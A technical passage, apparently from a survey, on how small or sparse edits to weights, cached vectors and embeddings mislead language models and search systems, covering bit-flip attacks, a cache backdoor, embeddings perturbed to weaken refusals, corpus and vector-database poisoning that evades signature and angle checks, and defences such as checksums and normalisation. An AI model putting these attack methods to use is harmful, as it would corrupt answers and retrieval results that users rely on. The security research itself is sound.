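None of these vectors seems to give a token the meaning of another word. Tarasov and colleagues put a trained vector in front of the passage it encoded, then gave the model ordinary tasks. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell moderately, and it almost lost the ability to generate answers. The vector overrides the model's normal processing, much as the edited "cf" overrode the rest of a film review.

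*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) tests edits that are small rather than sparse. Every coordinate of a question's embeddings can change, but each must stay close to its original value. The goal is to make the model's reasoning go wrong while its final answer stays right. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Embedding Poisoning* that perturbing input embeddings can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

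### Changing one weight

The smallest edits to large language models change a stored weight, which affects every input rather than one token. In *SBFA*, flipping a single bit cut MMLU exam scores to zero in all seven models tested in a 16-bit format. Qwen3-14B, for example, fell from 77 per cent. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the models had apparently stopped giving usable answers.

The search accepted only flips that kept the altered weight between the smallest and largest existing weights in its layer. A check for extreme values would miss such a change, although it would catch the single huge coordinate in the 300-coordinate example.

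The effect of changing a weight depends heavily on which weight it is. An earlier attack that flipped the signs of 500 weights left Qwen-1.8B with 94 per cent accuracy on film-review sentiment, but one well-chosen flip reduced its accuracy to zero. Each of the seven models had between 8 and 53 flips that could push its MMLU score below chance on their own. There may be more, because the search examined only 100 candidates at a time.

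These weights are separate from the coordinates of a token's embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, many of them lie in a matrix in one of the first layers, which carries the output of the layer's small network back into the token's vector. When the researchers excluded that matrix, they found 18 other damaging flips, mostly in the corresponding matrix of a neighbouring layer.

### Choosing a false answer

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, got models to give chosen false answers by flipping bits in the output layer, whose rows the model uses to score each possible next token. They asked each model to name the first president of the United States and the world's highest mountain. Getting the chosen false answer to both questions took 3 or 4 flips in Qwen3-8B (depending on the number format), 7 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B.

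The three models store the output layer separately from the input embedding table, so the flips did not change any token's input embedding. In a model with tied weights, the same flips would have changed input embeddings too, so this result is the closest of the bit-flip experiments to a sparse edit of token embeddings, although the flips could be spread over several tokens' rows.

One large enough change to an output row could put almost any token first, just as a large change to a stored item could put it first in a dot-product search. But Guo and colleagues kept each altered weight within the layer's normal range, which helps explain why they usually had to change several. When Llama-3.1-8B was about to write "George", that token scored 26.4 and "John" scored 17.4, so the flips had to close a gap of 9 points to make "John" the first choice.

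A less plausible answer starts further behind. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Chosen false answer | Flips needed | TriviaQA score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| William Henry Harrison, a later president | 1 | 49% |
| "Sakiko", an unrelated Japanese name | 8 | 33% |
| Mount Chimborazo, a real mountain | 3 | 62% |
| "Mount Anon", an invented mountain | 14 | 36% |
| Both plausible answers | 4 | 48% |
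| Both implausible answers | 32 | 32% |

One flip was enough to replace Washington with another president, so changing a single number can redirect an answer when the new answer is already a strong candidate. The side effects were considerable, although the paper describes the damage to unrelated tasks as limited. After the attack, the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored only 36 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. It scored 61 per cent after a different attack with 50 flips, so its original score was probably at least that high. Raising an output row's score for one question also raises it wherever the final vector is similar, which could explain part of the loss.

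Allowing flips anywhere in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the number of flips from 13 to 4. It also cut the model's score on school maths problems from 65 per cent to zero, so the attack produced its two false answers by severely damaging the model.

### Changing one number in a cached vector

A model also computes vectors for each token as it processes text. In every layer, a token's key vector helps determine how much attention later tokens give it, and its value vector supplies the information they take from it. Systems that serve many users often cache these vectors for instructions that begin every request, so all the requests use the same copy.

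Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, simulated an error in one number of one cached value vector in Qwen3-8B, leaving the keys unchanged. The error either changed the number's size by between a quarter and a half or reversed its sign, and they repeated the test at 30 random locations. This changes one coordinate of a token's vector, but the vector belongs to one layer and one passage, and the embedding table stays intact.

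The table shows what happened to answers that were correct before the change in size. Reversing the sign gave similar results.

| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Short factual answers (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

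An answer counted as changed if any of its text differed. A program or a chain of reasoning can change and still be right, but a changed answer to a trivia question is usually wrong. Even so, 59 per cent is probably too high, because automatic scoring rejected some acceptable variants, such as "Tamar River" for "Tamar". By the researchers' own reading, the figure is 47 per cent.

Some of these changes are no worse than ordinary variation. Grouping the requests differently for processing, with no flip, changed 11 per cent of the programming answers but made none of them wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, regrouping made 1.5 per cent of answers wrong, compared with 3.8 per cent for a flip. Nearly half of the wrong multiple-choice answers after a flip also lacked a required closing tag, so a simple format check would catch those.

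Almost all the harm was on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong even without the flip. On TriviaQA, these made up 11 per cent of the questions but accounted for all 204 wrong answers. The flip seems to change answers that were already uncertain, and it doesn't let the attacker choose which answers change or what they become. Flipping the top exponent bit, a much larger change, made the responses incoherent at two of the three locations tested.

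Because most of the wrong answers look like the model's ordinary mistakes, Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached numbers instead of the output. In their earlier work, the system computed a checksum when it stored each block of vectors and verified it before each use. This method detected all 120 simulated flips with no false alarms and little loss of speed.

Their locations were random, so the experiment does not show what a carefully chosen coordinate could do. The paper cites an attack called CacheTrap, which plants a backdoor (also called a trojan) by flipping one chosen bit in the cached values of a single request. This is evidence that changing one number can sometimes redirect a model, but that number is in a temporary vector deep inside the model, and the effect lasts only as long as the request's cache.

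## Can altered vectors mislead a search system?

Unlike a cached vector, a document's vector stays in a search system as long as the document does. The system compares many queries with it, so one altered vector can distort results for months.

Several experiments show that altered vectors can mislead search systems, in some cases for most queries. But the experiments change whole vectors, often indirectly by altering text or images, and none limits how many coordinates change.

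### Three places to alter a vector

Search by embeddings has three steps:

1. **Encode.** A model turns each document into a vector, and later does the same with each query.
2. **Store.** A database keeps the document vectors, often in compressed form.
3. **Rank.** The database compares the query's vector with the stored ones and returns the closest documents.

Many systems then hand those documents to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

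| What the attacker alters | What it affects |
|---|---|
| A word's row in the encoder's embedding table | Every query or document with that word that the model encodes from then on |
| A stored document vector | One document, in every search |
| A query vector | One search |

The effect of editing the embedding table depends on when the edit happens. If someone edits the "cat" row after the database has stored its document vectors, searches for "cat" use the new row while the stored vectors still reflect the old one, so queries and documents may no longer match. If the edit comes first, the vectors for queries and documents that contain "cat" shift together and may still match. The edit would then mostly harm searches for related words, such as "kitten".

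### Adding text to the training data

Schuster and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only add text to the corpus used to train static embeddings. Training gives two words similar vectors if they often occur together or with the same other words. "Horrible" and "terrible" rarely appear side by side, but their cosine similarity was 0.8 in one model trained on Wikipedia because they appear in similar contexts.

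The attack calculates which extra co-occurrences would move a word towards its target with the least added text, then adds them in nonsense sequences of up to 11 words. Some sequences contain only the word and its target. Others surround the word with ten words chosen to make its contexts resemble the target's.

In the main test, researchers added text to the whole of English Wikipedia to try to move 100 randomly chosen words towards 100 others. Before the attack, the typical word ranked around 180,000th to 190,000th among its target's neighbours, in a vocabulary of 400,000.

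| Embedding | Most sequences added per word | Median rank afterwards | Words in the target's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 100 coordinates | 1,250 | 2 | 72 of 100 |
| GloVe, 300 coordinates | 1,250 | 1 | 87 of 100 |
| Word2vec (skip-gram), 100 coordinates | 1,250 | 37 | 35 of 100 |
| Word2vec (skip-gram), 100 coordinates | 2,500 | 10 | 49 of 100 |

Tripling the number of coordinates in GloVe gave no protection, because training determines all of them. The result is also stronger than the control over "cf" in text classifiers, because the moved words were common and had meanings of their own. However, the test only checked whether the moved word appeared near its target, not whether the target had become the moved word's nearest neighbour.

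To mislead a search system, an altered word had to be among the target word's nearest neighbours. The team built a résumé search engine that added the nearest neighbours of each query word to the query, then matched keywords. An attacker could put a made-up word on a résumé, disguised as a Twitter handle, and poison Wikipedia so that the word became one of the nearest neighbours of "iOS". A recruiter's search for "iOS" would then also look for the made-up word.

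Adding an average of 661 sequences made the invented word the nearest neighbour in GloVe for 94 per cent of 18 job-related terms. In word2vec, adding about 215 sequences did so for 39 per cent. When the attack succeeded and the search engine added one neighbour for each word in the query, the median rank of the attacker's résumé rose from 88th to first for searches on the term alone, and from 103rd to sixth for full job titles.

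The same method affected other systems that relied on the embeddings. In a program that finds names in tweets, the strongest version cut the number of company names recognised as companies from 12 to 6 and raised the number mistaken for places from 4 to 19. A translation system gave a made-up English word the intended Spanish translation in 72 per cent of the cases where it translated the target word correctly.

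Filtering out improbable sentences with GPT-2 removed 80 per cent of the attack text, but it also removed 20 per cent of the real corpus. But when the attacker built the attack text from phrases already in the corpus, the made-up words still reached a median rank of 2 after a filter discarded half of all the text.

### Adding documents and images to the collection

Modern encoders compute a vector from a whole text, and many attackers cannot influence the encoder's training. An attacker who can publish a web page or product listing can still add an item to the search collection. The encoder computes that item's vector, so the attacker has to find content that produces a useful one.

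Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, looked for nonsense documents that a search engine would treat like real ones. Their method starts with a real document's contextual embeddings, which have 768 coordinates per token. A small network shifts these vectors, and a second network turns the shifted vectors back into text. Training rewards the first network for keeping the vectors close to the originals while making the words as different as possible. This limits the size of the shift, but every coordinate of every token can change.

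The reported success rates range from 98 per cent on one collection to 4 per cent on another, mainly because of how the paper defines success. An attack succeeds if the nonsense document ranks above at least one relevant document. This is much easier when a query has about 95 relevant documents, as in the first collection, than when it has one or two, as in the second. The share of attacks that put the nonsense document in the top ten is easier to compare across collections, and it was between 32 and 50 per cent on all six.

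Random changes worked far worse, as in the 300-coordinate example. When the researchers added random noise to the token vectors and turned the result back into text, the document reached the top ten less than 5 per cent of the time.

An attacker can control images and sound more finely than text, because their values can change by tiny amounts. Zhang, Fnu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, used this control to create "adversarial hubs", single items that match thousands of unrelated queries. They worked with encoders that place images, text and audio in one shared space, so that people can search for a picture with a caption. To make a hub, they averaged the vectors of 100 sample queries, then adjusted an ordinary picture until its vector pointed as closely as possible in the direction of that average. They could change every pixel, but could not move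 any colour value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

In a collection of 5,000 photographs, one such picture was the top result for an average of 21,136 of 25,000 captions over 100 attempts. The picture that naturally came first most often did so for only 102 captions. The gap is so large partly because images and captions occupy different regions of the shared space, so the hub can outrank the correct photograph without being very close to any caption. With the ImageBind encoder, a photograph and its correct caption had an average cosine of only 0.311, while the hub averaged 0.392 across all the captions.

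Image-to-image search was harder to attack. With the same encoder, the hub came first for 5.5 per cent of queries, although it reached the top ten for 88 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a demonstration system from Pinecone, a vector database company, without access to its encoder. The hub came first for 7.5 per cent of queries and reached the top five for 32 per cent.

One defence lowers the scores of items that turn up for too many sample queries. It kept general hubs out of first place, but hubs aimed at a single topic still came first for 95 per cent of the queries on that topic. The sample included too few queries on any one topic to expose them.

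### Shifting the tokens of a query

In *Deep Learning Based Dense Retrieval*, a student project at Georgia Tech, Zhong, Wu and Honda (2024) set out to study "poisoned" tokenizers but tested random errors. They picked between 5 and 20 per cent of the tokens in each query and added a random whole number from 0 to 9 to each one's position in the vocabulary. The model then fetched a different row of the embedding table, so "what is theraderm used for" became "what is inraderm used for". This could change every coordinate of the token's vector, but the table itself stayed intact.

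The table shows how often the top result was correct, averaged over three collections.

| Encoder | Unaltered queries | 5% of tokens shifted | 20% of tokens shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 77% | 74% | 60% |
| BERT | 76% | 72% | 57% |
| Contriever | 71% | 68% | 56% |
| DPR | 52% | 45% | 29% |
| SimCSE | 34% | 31% | 20% |

Zhong and colleagues list SimCSE among the least affected encoders, but only because it had fewer correct results to lose. At the highest rate of damage, it lost about 40 per cent of them, compared with 22 per cent for ANCE. The experiment shows that encoders tolerate some random damage to a query, but a malicious tokenizer could do much more harm by choosing which words to swap. Zhong and colleagues did not try to steer a search towards a particular document.

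### Writing vectors into the database

An attacker who can write to the database can insert a chosen vector directly, without finding text or images that produce it. According to *VectorSmuggle* (2026), major vector databases do not appear to check by default where a vector came from or whether someone has changed it since. Developers also download collections of text with ready-made vectors, and the publisher of such a collection can choose those vectors too.

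Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, sorted a database's vectors into more than 3,000 groups and inserted malicious vectors near the centre of each, where almost no real document lies. The malicious vectors were averages of existing ones.

The centre of a group of documents is a good position because it can be closer to a new query than any real document in the group. Suppose a group contains 100 document vectors of length one, every pair has a cosine of 0.5, and a new query also has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them. The query's cosine with their average is about 0.70, because averaging keeps what the documents have in common and cancels much of what distinguishes them.

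The malicious vectors made up 1 per cent of the database. On one collection of encyclopaedia text, they took 77 per cent of the top ten places, and at least one reached the top ten in 93 per cent of searches. On a collection of web passages with a different encoder, the figures were 30 and 46 per cent. In a database of a million vectors, an attacker would need 10,000 malicious ones, but wouldn't need to know anything about the queries. Poisoning three public collections with ready-made vectors put a malicious result in the top ten for 94 to 99 per cent of searches.

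These were new entries, and the attacker chose every coordinate. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) study a more limited edit, altering the vectors of real documents and restricting how far each may move. They consider small offline devices that receive updates containing text and its vectors. A digital signature shows who published an update, but not that the vectors match the text. A device can check this by recomputing each vector, but the check has to allow for small differences between hardware.

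How much an attacker can do within that allowance depends on how much closer the right passage is to the query than the runner-up is. If the right passage is at an angle of 50 degrees to the query and the runner-up is at 55, the margin is 5 degrees, so an attacker who can turn the runner-up's vector by more than 5 degrees can put it first. The share of searches an attacker could hijack is therefore the share whose margin is smaller than the permitted angle. Simulated attacks on 300 questions matched this rule exactly.

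The table gives results for questions about Wikipedia passages for which the search system originally ranked the right passage first. The last two columns show results for an attacker who knows other questions about the passage but not the exact query.

| Cosine the check requires | Permitted angle | BGE-M3 encoder | MiniLM encoder | BGE-M3, query unknown | MiniLM, query unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
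| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.904 | 25.3° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

A MiniLM user would need a check roughly as loose as the loosest one to accept vectors from a lower-precision version of the same model.

Promoting the runner-up is easiest. At very small angles, it is often a near-copy of the right passage, so the swap does little harm. Promoting one particular document is harder. The researchers added a note saying that the requested information was not available, and tried to get it into the top three for 100 different questions, choosing a new vector for each. The note reached the top three every time when there was no check on the vectors, 94 per cent of the time under the loosest check, and 2 per cent of the time when the check required a cosine of 0.999. Under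 the loosest check, a language model that answered from the search results got 39 per cent of its answers right, down from 75 per cent.

### How few coordinates would be enough?

These attacks show that moving a vector can mislead a search, and that a small move is often enough. They do not show how few coordinates an attacker would need to change. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have limited the number of coordinates an attacker may change in a stored vector.

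The margins allow a rough estimate of how many edits would put the runner-up first. In the 300-coordinate example, it took 60 edits to raise an unrelated document to a cosine of 0.5, but a runner-up starts much closer to the query. The median margin for BGE-M3 was 5.2 degrees. Suppose every vector has 1,024 coordinates of equal size, the runner-up is at 60 degrees to the query and the right passage is at 54.8. The runner-up and the query then have opposite signs in 256 places, and flipping about 40 of those signs, roughly 4 per cent of the coordinates, would put the runner-up first. Choosing the best possible values instead of flipping signs would reduce the number of edits by only about three. This estimate is for one query the attacker knows in advance, and vectors with rogue dimensions might need far fewer edits.

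An angle check would catch this sparse edit more easily than an edit to the whole vector. Turning the runner-up straight towards the query takes 5.2 degrees and changes nearly every coordinate a little. Flipping 40 signs turns it by about 23 degrees, because the change is limited to the coordinates the attacker picked. A check that requires a cosine of 0.999 would reject even one flip. The loosest check in the table would accept up to 49 flips, so it would let this attack through.

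Compression makes vectors even harder to check. Product quantisation, a common method, cuts each vector into short blocks and replaces each block with the number of the most similar pattern in a fixed list. The reconstructed vector can differ from the original by tens of degrees, so any check based on angle has to allow large differences.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis attacked a database of 57,638 documents compressed in this way. For each of 60 queries, they took an irrelevant document that ranked between 11th and 60th and replaced its block numbers with those that raised its score most. Then they undid the least useful replacements until the vector passed the check. All 60 altered vectors passed, and the chosen document ranked first for 25 per cent of the queries.

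This is the closest of these experiments to a sparse edit, because undoing replacements returns some blocks to their original values. But the limit was an angle of 38 degrees, and the results do not include how many blocks stayed changed. Each block covers eight coordinates, so one replacement can alter all eight.

The proposed remedy is to recompute the block numbers from the document's text instead of using angles. The system rejects entries that differ by more than rounding error and overwrites the accepted ones with its own numbers. This caught all 60 altered vectors. It should work equally well against an edit to a single block, provided that the text, the encoder and the list of patterns are genuine.

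## Does normalisation stop sparse edits?

Recomputing a stored vector from its text reveals an edit, but this requires the original text and the encoder. Rescaling requires only the vector, and most systems already do it at some stage. Some kinds of rescaling limit how much one coordinate can do, but others don't reduce the effect of a single huge value.

Researchers don't seem to have tested rescaling against an adversary who can change only k coordinates, so the edit counts below are calculations, mostly for the 300-coordinate example. The accuracy figures come from studies of compression and word similarity, which rescaled whole vectors but didn't attack them.

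### Scaling vectors to length one

Length normalisation, which divides every coordinate by the vector's length, protects stored items in a dot-product search. In the 300-coordinate example, lifting an unrelated item above a rival whose cosine with the query is 0.5 takes one edit without normalisation and 61 with it.

If the edited vector is the query, length normalisation doesn't change the ranking of words, because it divides all the query's scores by the same number. One edit can still put the target t ahead of the old word u, and 17 to 20 edits can make t the nearest word.

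A length check also misses any edit that preserves length, such as the whole-row edits of Yang and colleagues. Sparse edits can preserve length too. Swapping the first and last coordinates of the toy vector for "cat" turns (4, 2, 2, 1) into (1, 2, 2, 4), which still has length 5. Its nearest neighbour is now "truck", with a cosine of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for "dog".

### Limiting the size of each coordinate

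Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit. In the 300-coordinate example, this caps M, the size of a new value relative to the usual one. Overtaking u then takes 16 edits if the limit is nine times the usual size and 31 if it is four times. Clipping protects queries as well as stored items.

How much harm clipping does depends on whether the extreme values were useful. In static embeddings, they may do more harm than good. Zhelezniak, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Correlations between Word Vector Sets*, compared sentence similarity scores with human ratings. Rank correlation did better than ordinary correlation on embeddings with many extreme values, but ordinary correlation did almost as well once the highest and lowest 5 per cent of each vector's values were clipped.

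However, an attacker can move a limit that is calculated from the vector itself. With 300 coordinates, 5 per cent is 15 values at each end, and clipping reduces the 15 highest to the size of the 16th. An attacker who makes 17 equally large positive edits also controls the 16th value, so clipping doesn't reduce any of them. The example has about 75 coordinates where t is positive and u is negative, more than enough for this attack. A fixed limit based on unedited vectors avoids the problem.

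Max-abs scaling, which stretches the scale to fit the largest absolute value, can make a sparse edit more damaging. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) compared it with clipping on the BGE-large encoder, at three bits per coordinate. On two collections, clipping kept 97 and 99 per cent of retrieval quality, while max-abs scaling kept 77 and 73 per cent.

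If a system applies max-abs scaling to each vector separately and rounds to whole numbers from −3 to 3, any coordinate smaller than a sixth of the largest becomes zero. One edit with M above 6 would therefore set the other 299 coordinates to zero. Kisako and colleagues saw a similar loss without any attacker. A 4-bit format with coarse steps near zero did worse than a 2-bit one because it rounded many small coordinates to zero, while the 2-bit format kept their signs.

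### Keeping only the signs

Sign quantisation, or binary quantisation, stores one bit per coordinate, recording whether it is positive or negative. *Covariance Structure and Coordinate Heterogeneity Govern Binary Quantization of Contrastive Embeddings* (2026) writes the similarity of two such codes as

Σ sign(xᵢ) · sign(yᵢ) = D − 2H,

where D is the number of coordinates and H is the number of places where the signs differ. An edit to one coordinate changes this score by at most 2, however large the edit is. In the 300-coordinate example this sets M to 1, so overtaking u takes 76 edits. Lifting an unrelated stored item above a rival at 0.5 also takes 76, compared with 61 under length normalisation.

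The same work describes a 2-bit code whose second bit marks coordinates larger than the vector's average and doubles their weight. This raises M to 2 in the example and lowers the count to 51. The average is again computed from the vector itself, so one huge value can raise the average above every other coordinate and remove their second bits.

Codes with more bits rank items more accurately but give an attacker more room to alter the embedding. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) measured how often compression reverses a comparison between two items. In the table, "close" comparisons are the 20% with the smallest margins. The limits on M for 2 and 4 bits are assumptions about the range each code covers.

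| Bits per coordinate | Largest M | Edits to overtake u | Comparisons reversed | Close comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 38 | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 51 | 18.5% | 41.5% |
| 1 (sign only) | 1 | 76 | 35.9% | 47.1% |

Random guessing would reverse 50 per cent, so sign codes are almost useless for close comparisons. These figures average results from two sets of text embeddings and two sets of image descriptors, and may overstate the damage to text embeddings.

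*Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) gives an example where a query and a relevant passage have identical sign codes. Any other passage with the same code would tie with the relevant one for first place. An attacker may then need to flip only one sign to separate near neighbours.

Text retrieval encoders vary widely in how well they withstand sign quantisation. Tateno (2026), in *HAKARI-Bench*, compared 33 encoders on 551 tasks and found that neither model size nor vector length explains the differences. Tateno attributes them to how the encoders were trained.

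*Dimension vs. Precision* (2025) calls sign quantisation "catastrophic" for a small encoder with 384 coordinates, tested on one collection of scientific texts. The same encoder lost almost nothing with eight bits per coordinate. But Kisako and colleagues report only a small drop for Qwen3-Embedding-8B from quantisation alone. Keeping only the signs of 1,024 of gte-Qwen2's coordinates preserved 99.1 per cent of its sentence-similarity score, although that task is easier than retrieval.

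The loss can also be greater in a large database. In the three-bit study above, two-bit storage reduced retrieval quality by 1 to 4 per cent with 10,000 documents and by 10 to 23 per cent with 2.68 million.

Some systems make up for the lost precision by rescoring. They use the signs to pick a shortlist, then rank it with the original vectors, where the edited value has its full size. One huge edit still changes only one sign, so it can't bring an unrelated item onto the shortlist. But if the item is already there and the ranking uses dot products, the edit can put it first.

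Sign codes are also weak because a tiny edit can count as much as a huge one. A coordinate of 0.001 needs to move only slightly to change sign. Suppose a stored item is at 60 degrees to a query and its rival is at 54.8 degrees, as in the estimate for search margins, but the values now follow a bell curve. The share of coordinates where two such vectors differ in sign equals the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. With 1,024 coordinates, the item differs in sign from the query in about 341 and its rival in about 312.

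Thirty flips would therefore put the item first. An attacker could flip the smallest values among those 341 places and turn the original vector by less than one degree, compared with about 23 degrees in the earlier estimate, which used equal-sized coordinates. A system that checks the angle of the original vectors but ranks by sign would be much easier to fool.

### Comparing ranks instead of values

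Rank correlation keeps more information than using only the signs, and it still limits the effect of extreme values. Spearman correlation replaces each coordinate in the two vectors with its rank within its own vector, from 1 for the lowest to D for the highest, then computes an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. An extreme value can't have a rank above D or below 1, as Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019) note in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*.

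In this example, the starting vectors are x = (3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3) and y = (2, 3, 0, 1, −2, −1, −3). An edit then changes only the last coordinate of x.

| Last coordinate of x | Cosine with y | Spearman correlation with y |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (original) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 30 | −0.46 | 0.14 |
| 3,000 | −0.57 | 0.14 |

The edit moves the coordinate from the lowest rank to the highest and lowers the other six by one rank each. Raising that coordinate from 30 to 3,000 doesn't change any ranks, so the Spearman correlation stays the same.

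The drop is large because the vectors have so few coordinates. If two vectors start out identical, editing one coordinate of one vector can lower their Spearman correlation from 1 to no less than 1 − 6/(D + 1), where D is the number of coordinates. This minimum is 0.25 for seven coordinates and 0.98 for 300. Cosine can fall much further in the 300-coordinate example, where one huge edit can lower it from 1 to about 0.06 or −0.06.

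The highest rank is about 1.7 times as far from the middle as a typical rank is. Rank correlation therefore works roughly like clipping at M = 1.7, which suggests that overtaking u would take about 55 edits. With real vectors, an attacker might need fewer by picking coordinates where the target's own ranks are extreme.

The effect on accuracy depends on the embedding. Zhelezniak and colleagues compared each measure with human ratings of word similarity. The scores are correlations multiplied by 100.

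| Embedding | Word pairs | Cosine | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | SimLex-999 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| GloVe | SimVerb-3500 | 28.3 | 34.3 |
| GloVe | Rare words | 46.2 | 52.8 |
| word2vec | SimLex-999 | 44.2 | 43.9 |
| word2vec | SimVerb-3500 | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| word2vec | Rare words | 53.4 | 52.5 |

Switching to ranks helps GloVe because most of its vectors contain a few extreme values, which distort the cosine. Word2vec vectors have far fewer extreme values, so switching discards some information and gains nothing. These are static embeddings from the 2010s, and the results don't show how much performance a current text encoder would lose with ranks. The extra computation need not be a problem, since a database could store the ranks instead of the original values and search them as usual.

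### Standardising each coordinate

Standardisation subtracts a coordinate's mean μᵢ over the whole vocabulary or corpus and divides by its standard deviation σᵢ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Every coordinate then has the same spread, so none can dominate similarity just because its values are large. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, using human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. They averaged each word's contextual embeddings over 200 to 500 sentences and compared several ways of removing the influence of rogue dimensions.

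Standardisation worked best, improving agreement with the human ratings in every layer except the early ones of BERT. With it, the later layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, did about as well as the middle layers or better. Subtracting only the mean failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions there also vary a lot from token to token. Using Spearman correlation improved agreement in every layer of all four models, though often by less than standardisation did.

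Rescaling the similarity scores does not replace rescaling the vectors. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) use the scores of random items to set a new lower bound for similarity, but they note that this does not directly address rogue dimensions. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order also leaves the nearest neighbours unchanged.

Standardisation can also make it harder to raise a stored item's ranking for a query. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate accounts for nearly all of a typical vector's squared length, so editing it alone could bring an unrelated item's cosine with a query close to 0.99. After standardisation, a typical coordinate accounts for 1/768 of the squared length, and editing one coordinate can raise that cosine to about 0.04 at most.

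That ceiling comes from the cosine. Standardisation does not limit an edit made after the system has computed its means and standard deviations. Adding h to coordinate i adds h/σᵢ to its standardised value, and the attacker can make h as large as they like. If σᵢ is 0.02, a change of 1 becomes a change of 50.

Recomputing the means and deviations after the edit gives only weak protection. The huge value inflates that coordinate's deviation, which shrinks the coordinate for every word, so beyond a certain point, making the edit larger reduces its effect. But in the regular example with a vocabulary of N words, the edited coordinate can still contribute up to about √N/2 to a dot product, compared with 1 for an ordinary coordinate.

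With 100,000 words, this maximum is 158. Overtaking u requires more than 149, so a single edit is just enough. With a vocabulary the size of BERT's, the maximum is 87, and the attacker would need two edits. Clipping the standardised values at 3 would raise the number of edits needed to 38.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow normalised embeddings for a different reason in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2017). They trained classifiers to withstand small, harmful changes to word embeddings, with a limit on the total size of each change. Without normalisation, a classifier could have made those changes negligible by learning very long embedding vectors. Normalisation prevents this during training, but it does not restrict someone who edits a vector afterwards.

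### Normalisation inside a transformer

Transformers normalise vectors many times as they process a text. Standardisation compares one coordinate across many tokens, whereas layer normalisation works across the coordinates of one token. It subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain, and adds a learned offset. RMS normalisation, which Llama and Qwen models use, leaves out the average and the offset:

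yᵢ = gᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

Apart from the gains gᵢ, this is length normalisation with a target length of √d instead of one. The table shows its effect on a vector of 1,024 coordinates that all start at 1, when every gain is also 1.

| Value written into one coordinate | That coordinate after normalisation | Each other coordinate after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
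| 100 | 30.5 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 32.0 | 0.03 |

After normalisation, the edited coordinate can't exceed 32, the square root of 1,024, but the other 1,023 shrink almost to nothing because they share the same divisor. A small gain on the edited coordinate would not restore them, since the division has already happened. One large edit can therefore remove most of a token's original information from what the next part of the model receives.

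What happens after that depends on where the model normalises. Most current language models normalise a copy of the vector at the entrance to each block (the attention step or the small network in a layer) and add the block's result f to the original:

x ← x + f(norm(x))

The running total x, called the residual stream, is never normalised between blocks, so a value of 1,000 stays there unless a block adds roughly −1,000. BERT instead normalises after each addition, x ← norm(x + f(x)), and once before the first block.

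As a rough estimate, suppose every block adds random values of typical size 1. In a current model with 28 layers, the ordinary coordinates grow to about 7.5 over 56 blocks, while the edited coordinate stays near 1,000. The final normalisation reduces it to 31, close to the maximum of 32. In BERT, each normalisation would divide the edited coordinate by about 1.4, so it would fall from nearly 28 to below 1 after ten of the 24 blocks.

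Trained blocks don't add random values, so they may preserve an edit or cancel it. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the distinctive values of a rogue dimension often persist in the same coordinate from layer to layer, which they link to residual connections, the additions in the formulas above. They saw this in the other models and in BERT, which normalises after each addition, so normalising there doesn't necessarily make a large value fade.

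An edit that fades still affects the early blocks. The 64-coordinate edits controlled BERT classifiers despite all of BERT's normalisation layers. Fort's 256-coordinate edits also determined text that Pythia-1.4B generated, even though that model normalises the input to its blocks.

At the output, the model usually normalises its final vector, then takes the dot product with each row of the output table without normalising the rows. Increasing the size of one value in a row therefore raises that token's score without limit if the final vector has the same sign in that coordinate. Scaling the rows to length one would cap the score, but developers would probably have to train the model that way from the start, because the model may otherwise rely on differences in row length to make some tokens more likely than others.

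## Does redundancy protect a word's meaning?

Rescaling limits the effect of editing one coordinate. A system can also rely on numbers the attacker didn't change, such as the other coordinates of the same vector, another model's vector for the same word, or a stored copy of the original vector.

These methods can stop sparse edits in principle, but researchers have hardly tested them on word embeddings. They tested truncation and random subsets on images. They tested an ensemble of models on word embeddings, but against an attacker who replaced words in a text rather than editing coordinates. The edit counts for words in this section therefore come from calculations.

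### Dropping the most extreme products

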